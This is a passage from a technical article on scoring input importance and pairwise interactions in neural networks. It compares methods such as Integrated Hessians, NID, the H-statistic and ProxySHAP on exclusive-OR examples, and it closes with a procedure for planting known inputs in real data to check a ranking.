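Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ( x′ + αβ(x − x′) ) dα dβ

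The method is called Integrated Hessians, after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. Each input also gets its own entry, Γᵢᵢ, which is φᵢ minus the input's interactions with all the other inputs. All the entries add up to f(x) − f(x′).

For the smooth formula x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, the second derivative is −2 everywhere and the integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ = −½ at (1, 1):

| Score, with baseline (0, 0) | at (0, 0) | at (1, 1) |
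|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, x₁ and x₂ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ | 0, 0 | ½, ½ |
| Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ | 0, 0 | −½, −½ |

The interaction scores differ between the two cases, unlike the single-input scores. Janizek and colleagues found the same pattern in a neural network that represents XOR. An earlier method, which takes the second derivative at the case itself, detected no interaction in that network because the network's output was flat around all four XOR inputs.

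Janizek and colleagues interpret Γᵢᵢ as the main effect of input i, but it also includes part of the interactions. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), all four entries of Γ are ¼. Half of the product therefore counts as main effects, even though raising either input alone from the baseline doesn't change the output.

ReLU networks pose a further difficulty. They consist of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU in the trained network with a smooth approximation, softplus:

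(1/β)·log(1 + e^(βz))

The network doesn't need retraining. A larger β gives a closer approximation, while a smaller β requires fewer points to approximate the integral. But the choice of β can affect the scores. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Γ₁₂ for network A from the exclusive-OR test approaches −½·ln 2 ≈ −0.35 as β grows. For network B, whose crease runs along the whole path from the baseline, Γ₁₂ is −β/8, or −1.25 for β = 10 and −12.5 for β = 100. The sign is correct in both networks, but the size in B reflects only the smoothing. Janizek and colleagues recommend averaging over several baselines from the data when no single baseline is natural, but that doesn't help here because (0, 0) is the only corner that differs from (1, 1) in both inputs. The four-point contrast is −2 in both networks because it uses only the outputs at the corners.

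The advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed when there are many inputs, because software can calculate second derivatives for many pairs in parallel. For 1,000 cases with 500 inputs, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough sampling of Shapley interactions would take 1,000 hours. They also applied Integrated Hessians to a network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The most important single input was whether the pair included the drug venetoclax, but its score varied widely between cases. Part of the reason was a strong negative interaction with a second drug, artemisinin, which separate data confirmed. A ranking of single inputs would have put venetoclax first without showing that its benefit depends on the other drug.

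### Reading interactions from the weights

Neural Interaction Detection (NID), which Michael Tsang, Dehua Cheng and Yan Liu proposed in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, needs no data once the network is trained. It starts from the fact that inputs can interact only if their paths meet at a common hidden unit, and scores a pair by how strongly both inputs feed the same units:

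ω(a, b) = Σⱼ zⱼ · min( |w_aj|, |w_bj| )

The sum runs over the units of the first hidden layer. With one hidden layer, zⱼ is the absolute outgoing weight |vⱼ|. With more layers, each path from unit j to the output contributes the product of its absolute weights, and zⱼ is the sum of these products.

The smaller weight sets the strength because a unit that receives almost nothing from one of the inputs can hardly make them interact. To support this choice, Tsang and colleagues approximate ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) by the best-fitting quadratic function for inputs between −1 and 1. The absolute coefficient of x₁x₂ in that function is always between 0.6 and 0.75 times the smaller absolute weight. In their experiments, using the minimum also recovered more true interactions than five other ways of averaging the weights.

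Applied to networks A and B, each with a separate unit for 0.5·x₃, the formula finds the right pair:

| Pair | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1·1 + 2·1 = 3 | 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0 | 0 |

B is the network in which the connection-weight score is zero for x₁ and x₂. NID's scores also stay the same under rescaling, because NID multiplies incoming by outgoing weights. But they differ between A and B, even though the two networks have the same outputs on the data.

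NID can also raise false alarms. If x₁ and x₂ are never negative, ReLU(x₁ + x₂) is simply x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but the pair scores 1. Tsang and colleagues give a different example, in which two units cancel each other's nonlinearity:

ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) − ReLU(−w₁x₁ − w₂x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

They consider it unlikely in practice, since training would have to make the weights of both units match exactly. The first example requires only a unit that stays on for all the data.

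In deeper networks, NID can also miss an interaction, because it checks only the first hidden layer for units that combine inputs. Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂), and the second layer applies network A to h₁ and h₂. The output is the exclusive-OR of x₁ and x₂, but no first-layer unit receives both inputs, so the pair scores 0. Ordinary training seldom produces a first layer that keeps inputs this separate, and Tsang and colleagues justify checking only that layer by how well the method works in tests.

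For those tests they trained ReLU networks with four hidden layers and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, using ten artificial functions of ten inputs. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random interacting pair above a random non-interacting pair, so random guessing scores 0.5. NID averaged 0.92, compared with 0.87 for Additive Groves, a slower method that compares models with and without each interaction, and 0.76 for the H-statistic, described below. With 1,000 inputs and 950 interacting pairs, NID reached 0.984.

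Main effects can distort the scores, because a network may use shared hidden units to represent them. Tsang and colleagues therefore also gave each input its own small network alongside the main one. This raised the result on one function from 0.85 to 0.996, but lowered it on another from 0.98 to 0.70. The second function contained √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which three separate curves can approximate fairly well, so the small networks modeled part of a real interaction.

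### The H-statistic and a test on insurance data

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu's H-statistic (2008) uses only the model's predictions. For two inputs, one first calculates the average prediction for each combination of their values, leaving the other inputs as they are in the data. In the running example, this gives the following for x₁ and x₂:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
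| x₁ = 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

Subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean, then adding back the overall mean, removes the two main effects. This leaves −0.5 or +0.5 in each cell, with a variance of 0.25. H² is this variance divided by the variance of the original table, which is also 0.25, so H² = 1. For x₁ and x₃, nothing remains, so H² = 0.

*A Next-Generation Snow Albedo Parameterization for Climate Modeling using Constrained Machine Learning* (2026) reports H for all six pairs of inputs to a small neural network. The values range from 0.04 to 0.18, so interaction accounts for less than 5% of the variance by this measure. The paper concludes that the effects of single inputs summarise the network well.

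However, a low H can also result from a large main effect. Adding 5·x₁ to the running example leaves the exclusive-OR unchanged but raises the variance of the table from 0.25 to 6.5. H² falls to 0.038 and H to 0.196, which would also pass as weak, even though the interaction still contributes four times as much variance as x₃. Dividing by the variance can also make a negligible interaction look strong. If a network has learned a trace of noise such as 0.001·z₄z₅ from two irrelevant inputs, their H² is 1, the same as for exclusive-OR.

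*Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (Havrylenko and Heger, 2022) compared NID with the H-statistic for car insurance pricing. Insurers often set prices with formulas that contain only the interactions an actuary chooses, and the aim was to find the best interaction to add. On two million artificial records with two true interactions, both methods ranked the true pairs first and second. NID scored the true pairs 70.0 and 37.3, and a false pair 34.8. The H-statistic separated the true pairs from the false ones more clearly, with scores of 0.85 and 0.22 against 0.016 for the next pair.

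That result used only 10,000 records. With 100,000 records, several false pairs received H = 1, probably because the model's predictions hardly varied with those inputs. NID took 1.2 seconds once the network was trained, while the H-statistic took 40 seconds for the smaller sample and 350 for the larger. The comparison is imperfect because Havrylenko and Heger calculated NID on a neural network and H on an ensemble of decision trees.

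On 678,013 real French policies, the methods' rankings were less similar. NID ranked vehicle age with bonus-malus (a rating based on the driver's past claims) first, and the H-statistic ranked that pair fifth. The H-statistic ranked vehicle age with fuel type first, and NID ranked it second. Havrylenko and Heger then tried NID's ten highest-ranked pairs in the pricing formula. By one criterion of fit, the best pair was bonus-malus with region, whose H-statistic was zero. By another, it was vehicle age with fuel type.

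Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, applied a stricter test to the same data. Their method, LENS, trains two models on separate parts of the data and removes the main effects from each pair's table, as above. It ranks pairs by the variance that remains in the first model's table, without dividing it, and keeps a pair only if the second model reproduces enough of the same pattern. Over five random splits of the data, LENS kept vehicle age with fuel type every time but bonus-malus with region only once. On average, the second model reproduced 96% of the pattern for vehicle age with fuel type and 20% of the pattern for bonus-malus with region. The eleven pairs that LENS kept in at least four splits included all five for which Havrylenko and Heger had found an H clearly above zero.

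Gao and Sun also compared the scores on twelve functions with known interactions, measuring what share of the fifteen highest-ranked pairs were true interactions. On neural networks, their undivided variance scored 0.95, Integrated Hessians 0.94 and NID only 0.67, even though ten of the twelve functions come from the benchmark on which Tsang and colleagues had tested NID. On tree ensembles, the undivided variance scored 0.88 and H² only 0.48, so most of H²'s errors came from the division.

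Correlated inputs complicate all these methods. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025), which proposes a network with a separate term for every pair of inputs, warns that H² is unreliable when inputs are highly correlated, because it averages predictions over input combinations that may never occur. Hu and colleagues point out that if x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal, the product x₁x₂ is nearly x₁², so a model can represent part of the interaction as a curved main effect.

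### Searching many pairs and larger groups

With 1,000 inputs there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, too many to test each one by retraining the network. For 50 inputs, which form 1,225 pairs, Gao and Sun calculate that confirming three pairs with a test based on refitting the model would take about 63,000 refits, or five days on one graphics processor. LENS takes about four minutes because it trains only two models and otherwise just runs them.

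A screen called FAST needs less computation and works on the errors that remain after fitting the main effects. For each pair, it divides the plane of the two inputs into four quadrants, fits a constant in each, and records how much the error falls. This suits exclusive-OR, whose four corners fall into separate quadrants. But GAMI-Net, one of the methods that Hu and colleagues describe, applies FAST only to pairs in which at least one input has a main effect. In the running example, it would test x₃ with each of the other inputs, find no interaction, and never test x₁ with x₂. Hu and colleagues' own method fits small trees to every pair, including x₁ with x₂.

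Searches for larger groups often rely on similar shortcuts. At each hidden unit, NID considers only the two inputs with the largest absolute weights, then the largest three, and so on. This gives at most one candidate of each size per unit, rather than every possible group. Each candidate at a unit contains all the smaller ones. When Tsang and colleagues tested functions whose interactions were not nested in this way, NID found only 19% to 30% of the interactions. It also tends to report x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairwise interactions, as one interaction among three inputs.

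*H-Sets* (2026), a method for image classifiers, finds interacting pairs from second derivatives and then expands them into larger sets. It assumes that if three inputs interact, every two of them do. This is true for the parity of three inputs when the third input is fixed, since the contrast for each pair is then −2 or +2. It fails for scores such as the H-statistic and LENS, which average each pair's effect over the third input first and therefore give every pair a score of 0.

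For long texts, where every word or sentence is an input, *SPEX* (2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and searches for them without listing the rest. In one question-answering example, the text was too long for the other three-way methods, but SPEX identified the three sentences that people had marked as jointly necessary. SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to search 100 inputs for interactions among up to five of them.

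*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold. The method hides random sets of inputs, records the model's outputs, fits an ensemble of decision trees to them, and extracts the interactions from the trees. The reduction depends on interactions being hierarchical, meaning that an important group of inputs usually contains smaller important groups. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, over 80% of the groups formed by removing one member from an important group were also important.

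Exclusive-OR is the extreme exception, because neither input has a main effect. A decision tree is grown one split at a time, each chosen for its immediate benefit, and splitting on x₁ alone brings none, so the trees may find the pair only by chance. SPEX doesn't assume a hierarchy, so it is the safer choice if parity-like interactions are plausible and there is enough compute for the extra runs.

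*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) also fits trees to the model's outputs but adds an optional correction. Its method, ProxySHAP, calculates exact interaction scores for the trees, and the correction then estimates the interactions in the part of the outputs that the trees did not reproduce. On 54 datasets, ProxySHAP was more accurate than ProxySPEX, often by a large factor. Without the correction, it could handle more than 1,000 inputs.

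The uncorrected version gives zero to any group whose inputs never appear on the same path through a tree, so it cannot detect an exclusive-OR that the trees missed. The correction can recover that interaction, but its random error grows quickly with the size of the group. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for fewer than 30 inputs, or when the number of model runs far exceeds n^(k−1) for groups of up to k among n inputs. For triples among 100 inputs, that means far more than 10,000 runs.

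## Checking a ranking against known answers and repeated training

Small networks built by hand show that a ranking can go wrong, but not how often this happens in networks trained on data. To find out, researchers can simulate data, so that they know which inputs matter, and check whether the ranking recovers them. They can also train the same network several times from different random starting weights and check whether the ranking stays the same.

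### Simulated data

Olden and colleagues published the best-known simulation in 2004. An earlier comparison of eight methods had used a real dataset, where nobody knows the true importance of the inputs. Olden and colleagues instead generated data from relationships they had defined and compared each method's ranking with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for the connection-weight score and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods, with Garson's score last. Only the connection-weight score consistently put all the inputs in the right order. The others ranked only the first few correctly, or none.

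The abstract describes the data as having "defined (and consequently known) numeric relationships", which doesn't specify whether any inputs interacted. If their effects were additive, the test suited the connection-weight score, which equals the regression coefficient in a network without activation functions. We therefore can't infer from the figure of 0.92 how well the score would work on exclusive-OR.

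Other simulations have been less favourable to connection weights. *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance* proposes randomising one input at a time and measuring how much predictive ability the network loses. On simulated data with linear, nonlinear and collinear relationships, this method ranked the inputs correctly every time and did at least as well as connection weights. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, criticises most earlier comparisons for shared methodological shortcomings. His own simulation favours Garson's score over connection weights, the reverse of the 2004 result.

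The formulas suggest how both simulations could be right. Keeping the signs helps when opposing paths cancel and hurts when they respond in different cases, so which method does better may depend on the data the researcher chose to simulate. Users of the R package NeuralNetTools are likely to learn of only one result, because the manual page for its connection-weight score, *olden*, cites the 2004 simulation but not Fischer's paper.

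A simulation with a known interaction comes from Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*. They used a standard test function by Jerome Friedman:

y = 10·sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The ten inputs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the last five have no effect on the output. A network with eight hidden units, trained with weight decay on 500 cases, explained 94% of the variance in cross-validation. Noise limits this figure to about 96%, so the network had learned the function well. Even so, Garson's score ranked the irrelevant x₈ above x₅, and the connection-weight score ranked the irrelevant x₁₀ above x₂.

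The second error is more serious. The variance involving each input is 8.3 for x₄, 6.5 each for x₁ and x₂, 2.2 for x₃ and 2.1 for x₅. The connection-weight score therefore ranked an input with no effect above one of the three most important. The interaction between x₁ and x₂ is also mild, accounting for only 7.5% of the function's variance, and both inputs have large main effects that a score could have found. But this result comes from one network trained once, so it shows that such errors happen but not how common they are.

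Greenwell and colleagues' own score ranked all five relevant inputs first. For each input, it plots the model's average prediction against the input's value and measures how far the curve is from flat. On the running example, y = (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5·x₃, this score would miss x₁ and x₂, giving both zero, because their curves are flat.

The companion score for interactions would also fail on an exclusive-OR. It measures how much the importance of one input varies with the value of the other, but x₂ changes only the direction of x₁'s effect, so the score is 0. The same score did find the right pair on Friedman's function, where the interaction is mild. Success on a mild interaction is therefore weak evidence that the score can detect a severe one.

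### What counts as the right answer

A simulation needs a true ranking to compare with, and the formula that generates the data doesn't always provide one. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises an older benchmark by Cortez and Embrechts for inferring importance from the form of the function even when the function is nonlinear. The framework instead derives importance from the model's behaviour.

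A trained network may also have learned something other than the formula. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that an imperfectly trained network is not guaranteed to reflect the true importance of the inputs in the data. If a network has failed to learn an exclusive-OR, a score that ranks the exclusive-OR's inputs last describes the network correctly, but a benchmark would mark that ranking wrong. *XAI-Units* therefore tests methods on networks with handcrafted weights, much like networks A to E above.

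*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) separates the two sources of error by running every test twice. It first applies each explanation method to the true function, so any error comes from the method. It then applies the method to a neural network, a random forest and an ensemble of boosted trees, all fitted to noisy samples. One of its eight scenarios is the running example with five more inputs.

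Another way to limit the problem is to score methods only on cases that the network gets right. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) does this for networks with 20 inputs. Out of 1,000 test cases, about 921 remained when the true function was linear and about 840 when it contained interactions. The benchmark defines the correct scores for interactions as the slope of the true function times the input. This favours methods based on slopes, which would look worse if the benchmark used the loss of accuracy instead.

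### Benchmarks with an exclusive-OR

Some benchmarks deliberately include an exclusive-OR. In *XAI-TRIS*, a set of artificial pictures, the relevant pixels belong to tetrominoes (shapes made of four squares) on a noisy background. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses a version with 40,000 pictures of 64 × 64 pixels. In the exclusive-OR task, two tetrominoes appear in every picture, and only their signs depend on the class. Researchers can compare a method's score for each pixel with the known position of the shapes.

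*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) tested popular explanation methods on one linear and three nonlinear tasks of this kind. The methods often did no better than random scores or a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use the network. They also assigned importance to pixels with no statistical relationship to the class.

Some of these false alarms may be correct about the network. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus some noise, x₂ is the same noise alone, and the task is to predict the signal. The perfect prediction is x₁ − x₂. By itself, x₂ is unrelated to the signal, but removing it raises the squared error from 0 to 0.5 if the signal and noise each have variance 1. Inputs like x₂ are called suppressors, and *XAI-TRIS* includes them by design. A method that gives x₂ a high score correctly identifies an input the network needs, even though x₂ is not associated with the outcome.

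Benchmarks for selecting inputs have given mixed results on exclusive-OR. *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning* (2020) used a four-class version with three relevant inputs. The paper's own method, random forests and four other methods found all three in each of five data splits. The rest failed. AvGrad, which is based on average gradients, was not among the successful methods, as one would expect if slopes of opposite sign cancel.

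*How good Neural Networks interpretation methods really are?* (2023) used data with many inputs and few cases. Random forests and Relief, a method that compares each case with its nearest neighbours, beat the methods based on neural networks on every dataset except the exclusive-OR, the only one in which no single input was related to the outcome. A method's average over all the datasets is therefore a poor guide to how it handles pure interactions.

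### Training the network again

Retraining doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it also works on real data. To compare the rankings from two runs, researchers usually calculate Spearman's rank correlation. For n inputs without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the number of places by which input i moves from one ranking to the other. The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, and it averages 0 for random orders.

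In Theiss and colleagues' 296 successful exclusive-OR networks with 0.5·x₃ added, the absolute connection-weight score ranks x₃ first in 171 and last in 125, with x₁ and x₂ tied. The rank correlation between two networks is 1 if x₃ has the same rank in both and −1 if it doesn't, and the average over all pairs is 0.02. Anyone who retrained such a network a few times would soon see that the ranking depends on the random start.

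Luíza da Costa, Dias de Lima and Barbosa (2021), in *Evaluation of feature selection methods based on artificial neural network weights*, applied this idea to Garson's score, the connection-weight score and Yoon's score. They used the rankings from differently initialised networks as votes on each input's position and measured how well the votes agreed. All three scores were fairly stable on artificial data but much less stable on real data, so success on simulated data is a poor guide to stability in practice.

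*Uso e estabilidade de seletores de variáveis baseados nos pesos de conexão* (Costa, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the same subject, covers 16 real datasets and 44 network designs. Stability differed significantly between scores and between training settings. Sixteen of the designs were extreme learning machines, in which the incoming weights keep their random starting values and training sets only the outgoing weights. The cancelling form of Garson's score uses only incoming weights, so its ranking in such a network is random.

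### Stability of rankings based on behaviour

Retraining a network can also change measures taken from its behaviour. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 5,396 matches from Europe's five leading leagues. Their models predicted the goal difference from 17 event counts, such as shots on target, passes and tackles. They trained each model five times and ranked the inputs by mean absolute SHAP value. They then applied the same models, without further training, to 17 matches of a Taiwanese university team.

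As a cross-check, they also calculated a counterfactual score. This moves one input to a level one standard deviation above or below its average in the elite leagues, unless it is already beyond that level, and records how much the prediction changes. The table gives the mean rank correlations:

| | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP rankings from different runs, elite leagues | 0.909 | 0.990 |
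| SHAP rankings from different runs, university team | 0.231 | 0.988 |
| SHAP against counterfactual score, elite leagues | 0.826 | 0.932 |
| SHAP against counterfactual score, university team | 0.323 | 0.420 |

With 17 inputs, a correlation of 0.909 means that an input typically moves about two places between runs. The ranking is then stable enough to distinguish the top of the list from the bottom, but not fourth place from fifth. At a correlation of 0.231, an input typically moves six places, compared with seven if the orders were random.

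Tsai and colleagues interpret the instability as a sign that university football has no settled ranking of success factors. The random forest's 0.988 on the same 17 matches makes this doubtful. A simpler explanation is that the five networks agree on matches like those they were trained on, but their training doesn't determine their outputs for other kinds of match. Networks A and B similarly agree at the corners of the square but not inside it.

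Part of the variation may also come from the explanation method. For neural networks, Tsai and colleagues used a SHAP program called DeepExplainer. It builds on DeepLIFT, which can fail implementation invariance. The program's comparison cases also changed from run to run.

Claborne, Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics*, found that rankings varied more between training runs with the same program. Their networks distinguished infected from uninfected human lung cells by the levels of thousands of proteins, fats and other molecules, with only 60 samples in one dataset and 120 in the other. Over ten training runs, some molecules ranked among the most important in one run and below the median in another. Others usually ranked near the bottom but occasionally near the top, so a researcher who trained only one network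 could wrongly conclude that one of them was important.

Adding up to 4,000 columns of random noise disturbed the order of the real inputs further. Claborne and colleagues measured this with a weighted Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that gives more weight to agreement at the top of the list. Spearman's rank correlation, by contrast, treats a move from 1st to 5th place the same as a move from 13th to 17th. Adjusting the layer sizes to the number of inputs made the rankings more stable but reduced accuracy in one design, and made the rankings less stable in another.

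The selected molecules were useful even though their ranks shifted between runs. On a harder task with several classes, random forests given only the top tenth of the molecules scored 0.75 and 0.71 for the two network designs, compared with 0.71 and 0.76 for the full networks. Guessing scores 0.5. Many molecules probably carry overlapping information, so different runs can pick different molecules and predict equally well. Claborne and colleagues advise training several networks and checking how much each input's rank varies.

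### Stable rankings that are wrong

Averaging the scores over many runs does not correct the ranking. For the 296 exclusive-OR networks, the average absolute connection-weight score is 125/296 = 0.42 for x₁ and x₂, compared with 0.5 for x₃. With signs kept, the averages for x₁ and x₂ are −0.02 and +0.02. Both kinds of average wrongly rank x₃ first, and more runs would only make them more precise.

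A score can also give the same wrong answer in every run. The main-effect share ranks x₃ first for any network that has learned the running example, so its rank correlation across runs is 1. With a last term of 1.2·x₃, weight size wrongly ranks x₃ last in the networks with the smallest weight penalty, and better training reproduces this error more reliably.

The football study may contain a real example. On the university matches, the random forest's SHAP rankings hardly changed between runs, but their correlation with the counterfactual score was only 0.42. SHAP and the counterfactual score measure somewhat different things, so both could be right, but the 0.988 doesn't establish which inputs matter.

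Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, keep the two properties apart formally. They run an explanation method many times on one case and record which inputs it marks as relevant each time. For a claim such as "x₁ and x₂ are relevant", they calculate

weight of evidence = log( odds of the claim after the runs / odds before the runs )

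where the odds after the runs come from the share of runs that reproduce the claim. If the claim comes from the method's own average, the result measures stability. If it comes from known facts, the result measures alignment with them. They prove that as the variation between runs shrinks to zero, the evidence for the method's own average grows without limit, whether or not that average is correct. Their runs repeat the explanation and not the training, but the same reasoning applies to retraining.

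### Weight size inside the network

Two recent studies examine whether large weights mark the important parts of a network. They concern hidden units and single weights rather than inputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about ranking inputs.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. They switched off hidden units in many combinations and used Shapley's rule to divide the network's accuracy among the units. They then compared each unit's share with the average absolute size of its incoming and outgoing weights. Without a penalty on weights, the two were almost uncorrelated in networks with about 50 hidden units, just enough for the task, and the correlation rose in larger networks. With an L1 penalty, which penalises the sum of absolute weights, the correlation was high at every network size.

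Dixit and colleagues suggest that every unit in a minimal network contributes, so weight size can't separate important units from unimportant ones. Rescaling may be another reason, since a ReLU unit's weights have no fixed scale without a penalty on their size. Either way, the result agrees with the earlier finding that the case for using weight size depends on how the network was trained.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) set individual weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy. At most about 25% of the largest tenth of the weights were also in the most important tenth, compared with 10% expected by chance. The largest weights did matter as a group, though. Adding the same small amount to every weight in the largest tenth of one network reduced its accuracy by 45 percentage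 points, compared with 6 for a random tenth.

When Chen and colleagues removed the top tenth of the weights and retrained the rest, accuracy did not recover. In the two larger networks, the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and the networks could compensate for losing the other large weights. The 25% overlap is probably too low. Chen and colleagues note that removing one weight from a large network changes accuracy by little more than noise, which makes the ranking by importance unreliable. They report no variance estimates.

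### Planting an exclusive-OR

Anyone who wants to check a ranking on their own data can combine the two checks by adding inputs whose importance they know. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) offers a simple dataset for practice, with 1,000 cases and ten inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The label is the exclusive-OR of the first two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. Adding inputs of known importance to real data is a better test, because it keeps the noise and correlations that will be present when the ranking is used.

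1. Create four new columns, p, q, r and s, with independent random values of 0 or 1. Add c·[(p XOR q) + 0.5·r] to the outcome and leave s as pure noise. The correct order is p and q tied, then r, then s. Choose c so that c²/4, the squared error from losing p, is similar to the loss from removing a real input of interest. For a yes-or-no outcome, replace the labels of a random 10% of cases with p XOR q, and those of another 5% with r.

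2. Train the network and check that it has learned the exclusive-OR. On new cases, the four-point contrast for p and q should average about −2c, or −0.2 if the output is a probability. *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks* (2020) treats exclusive-OR among irrelevant inputs as a hard case for training. If the contrast is near zero, the network needs more hidden units, more data or another random start before the test can say anything about the score.

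3. Repeat the training at least ten times from different random weights, using the settings of the network whose ranking is in question. Draw new values for the planted columns in some of the runs, since a noise column can correlate with the outcome by accident.

4. Calculate the ranking for each run. Record the places of p, q, r and s, and the average rank correlation between runs for the real inputs.

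| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| p and q above r, and r above s, in nearly every run | The score can detect an exclusive-OR of this size in this kind of network |
| r above p and q in nearly every run | The score is stable but misses the interaction |
| The order of p, q and r changes between runs | The ranking depends on the random start, and averaging may not correct it |
| s often above r, or above p and q | The score can't separate real effects of this size from noise |

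The noise column, s, also gives a rough threshold for the real inputs. An irrelevant input should rank above s in about half of the runs, so only inputs that rank above s in nearly every run can be distinguished from noise. Ranking below s doesn't prove that an input is irrelevant if the same score also ranks p and q below s.
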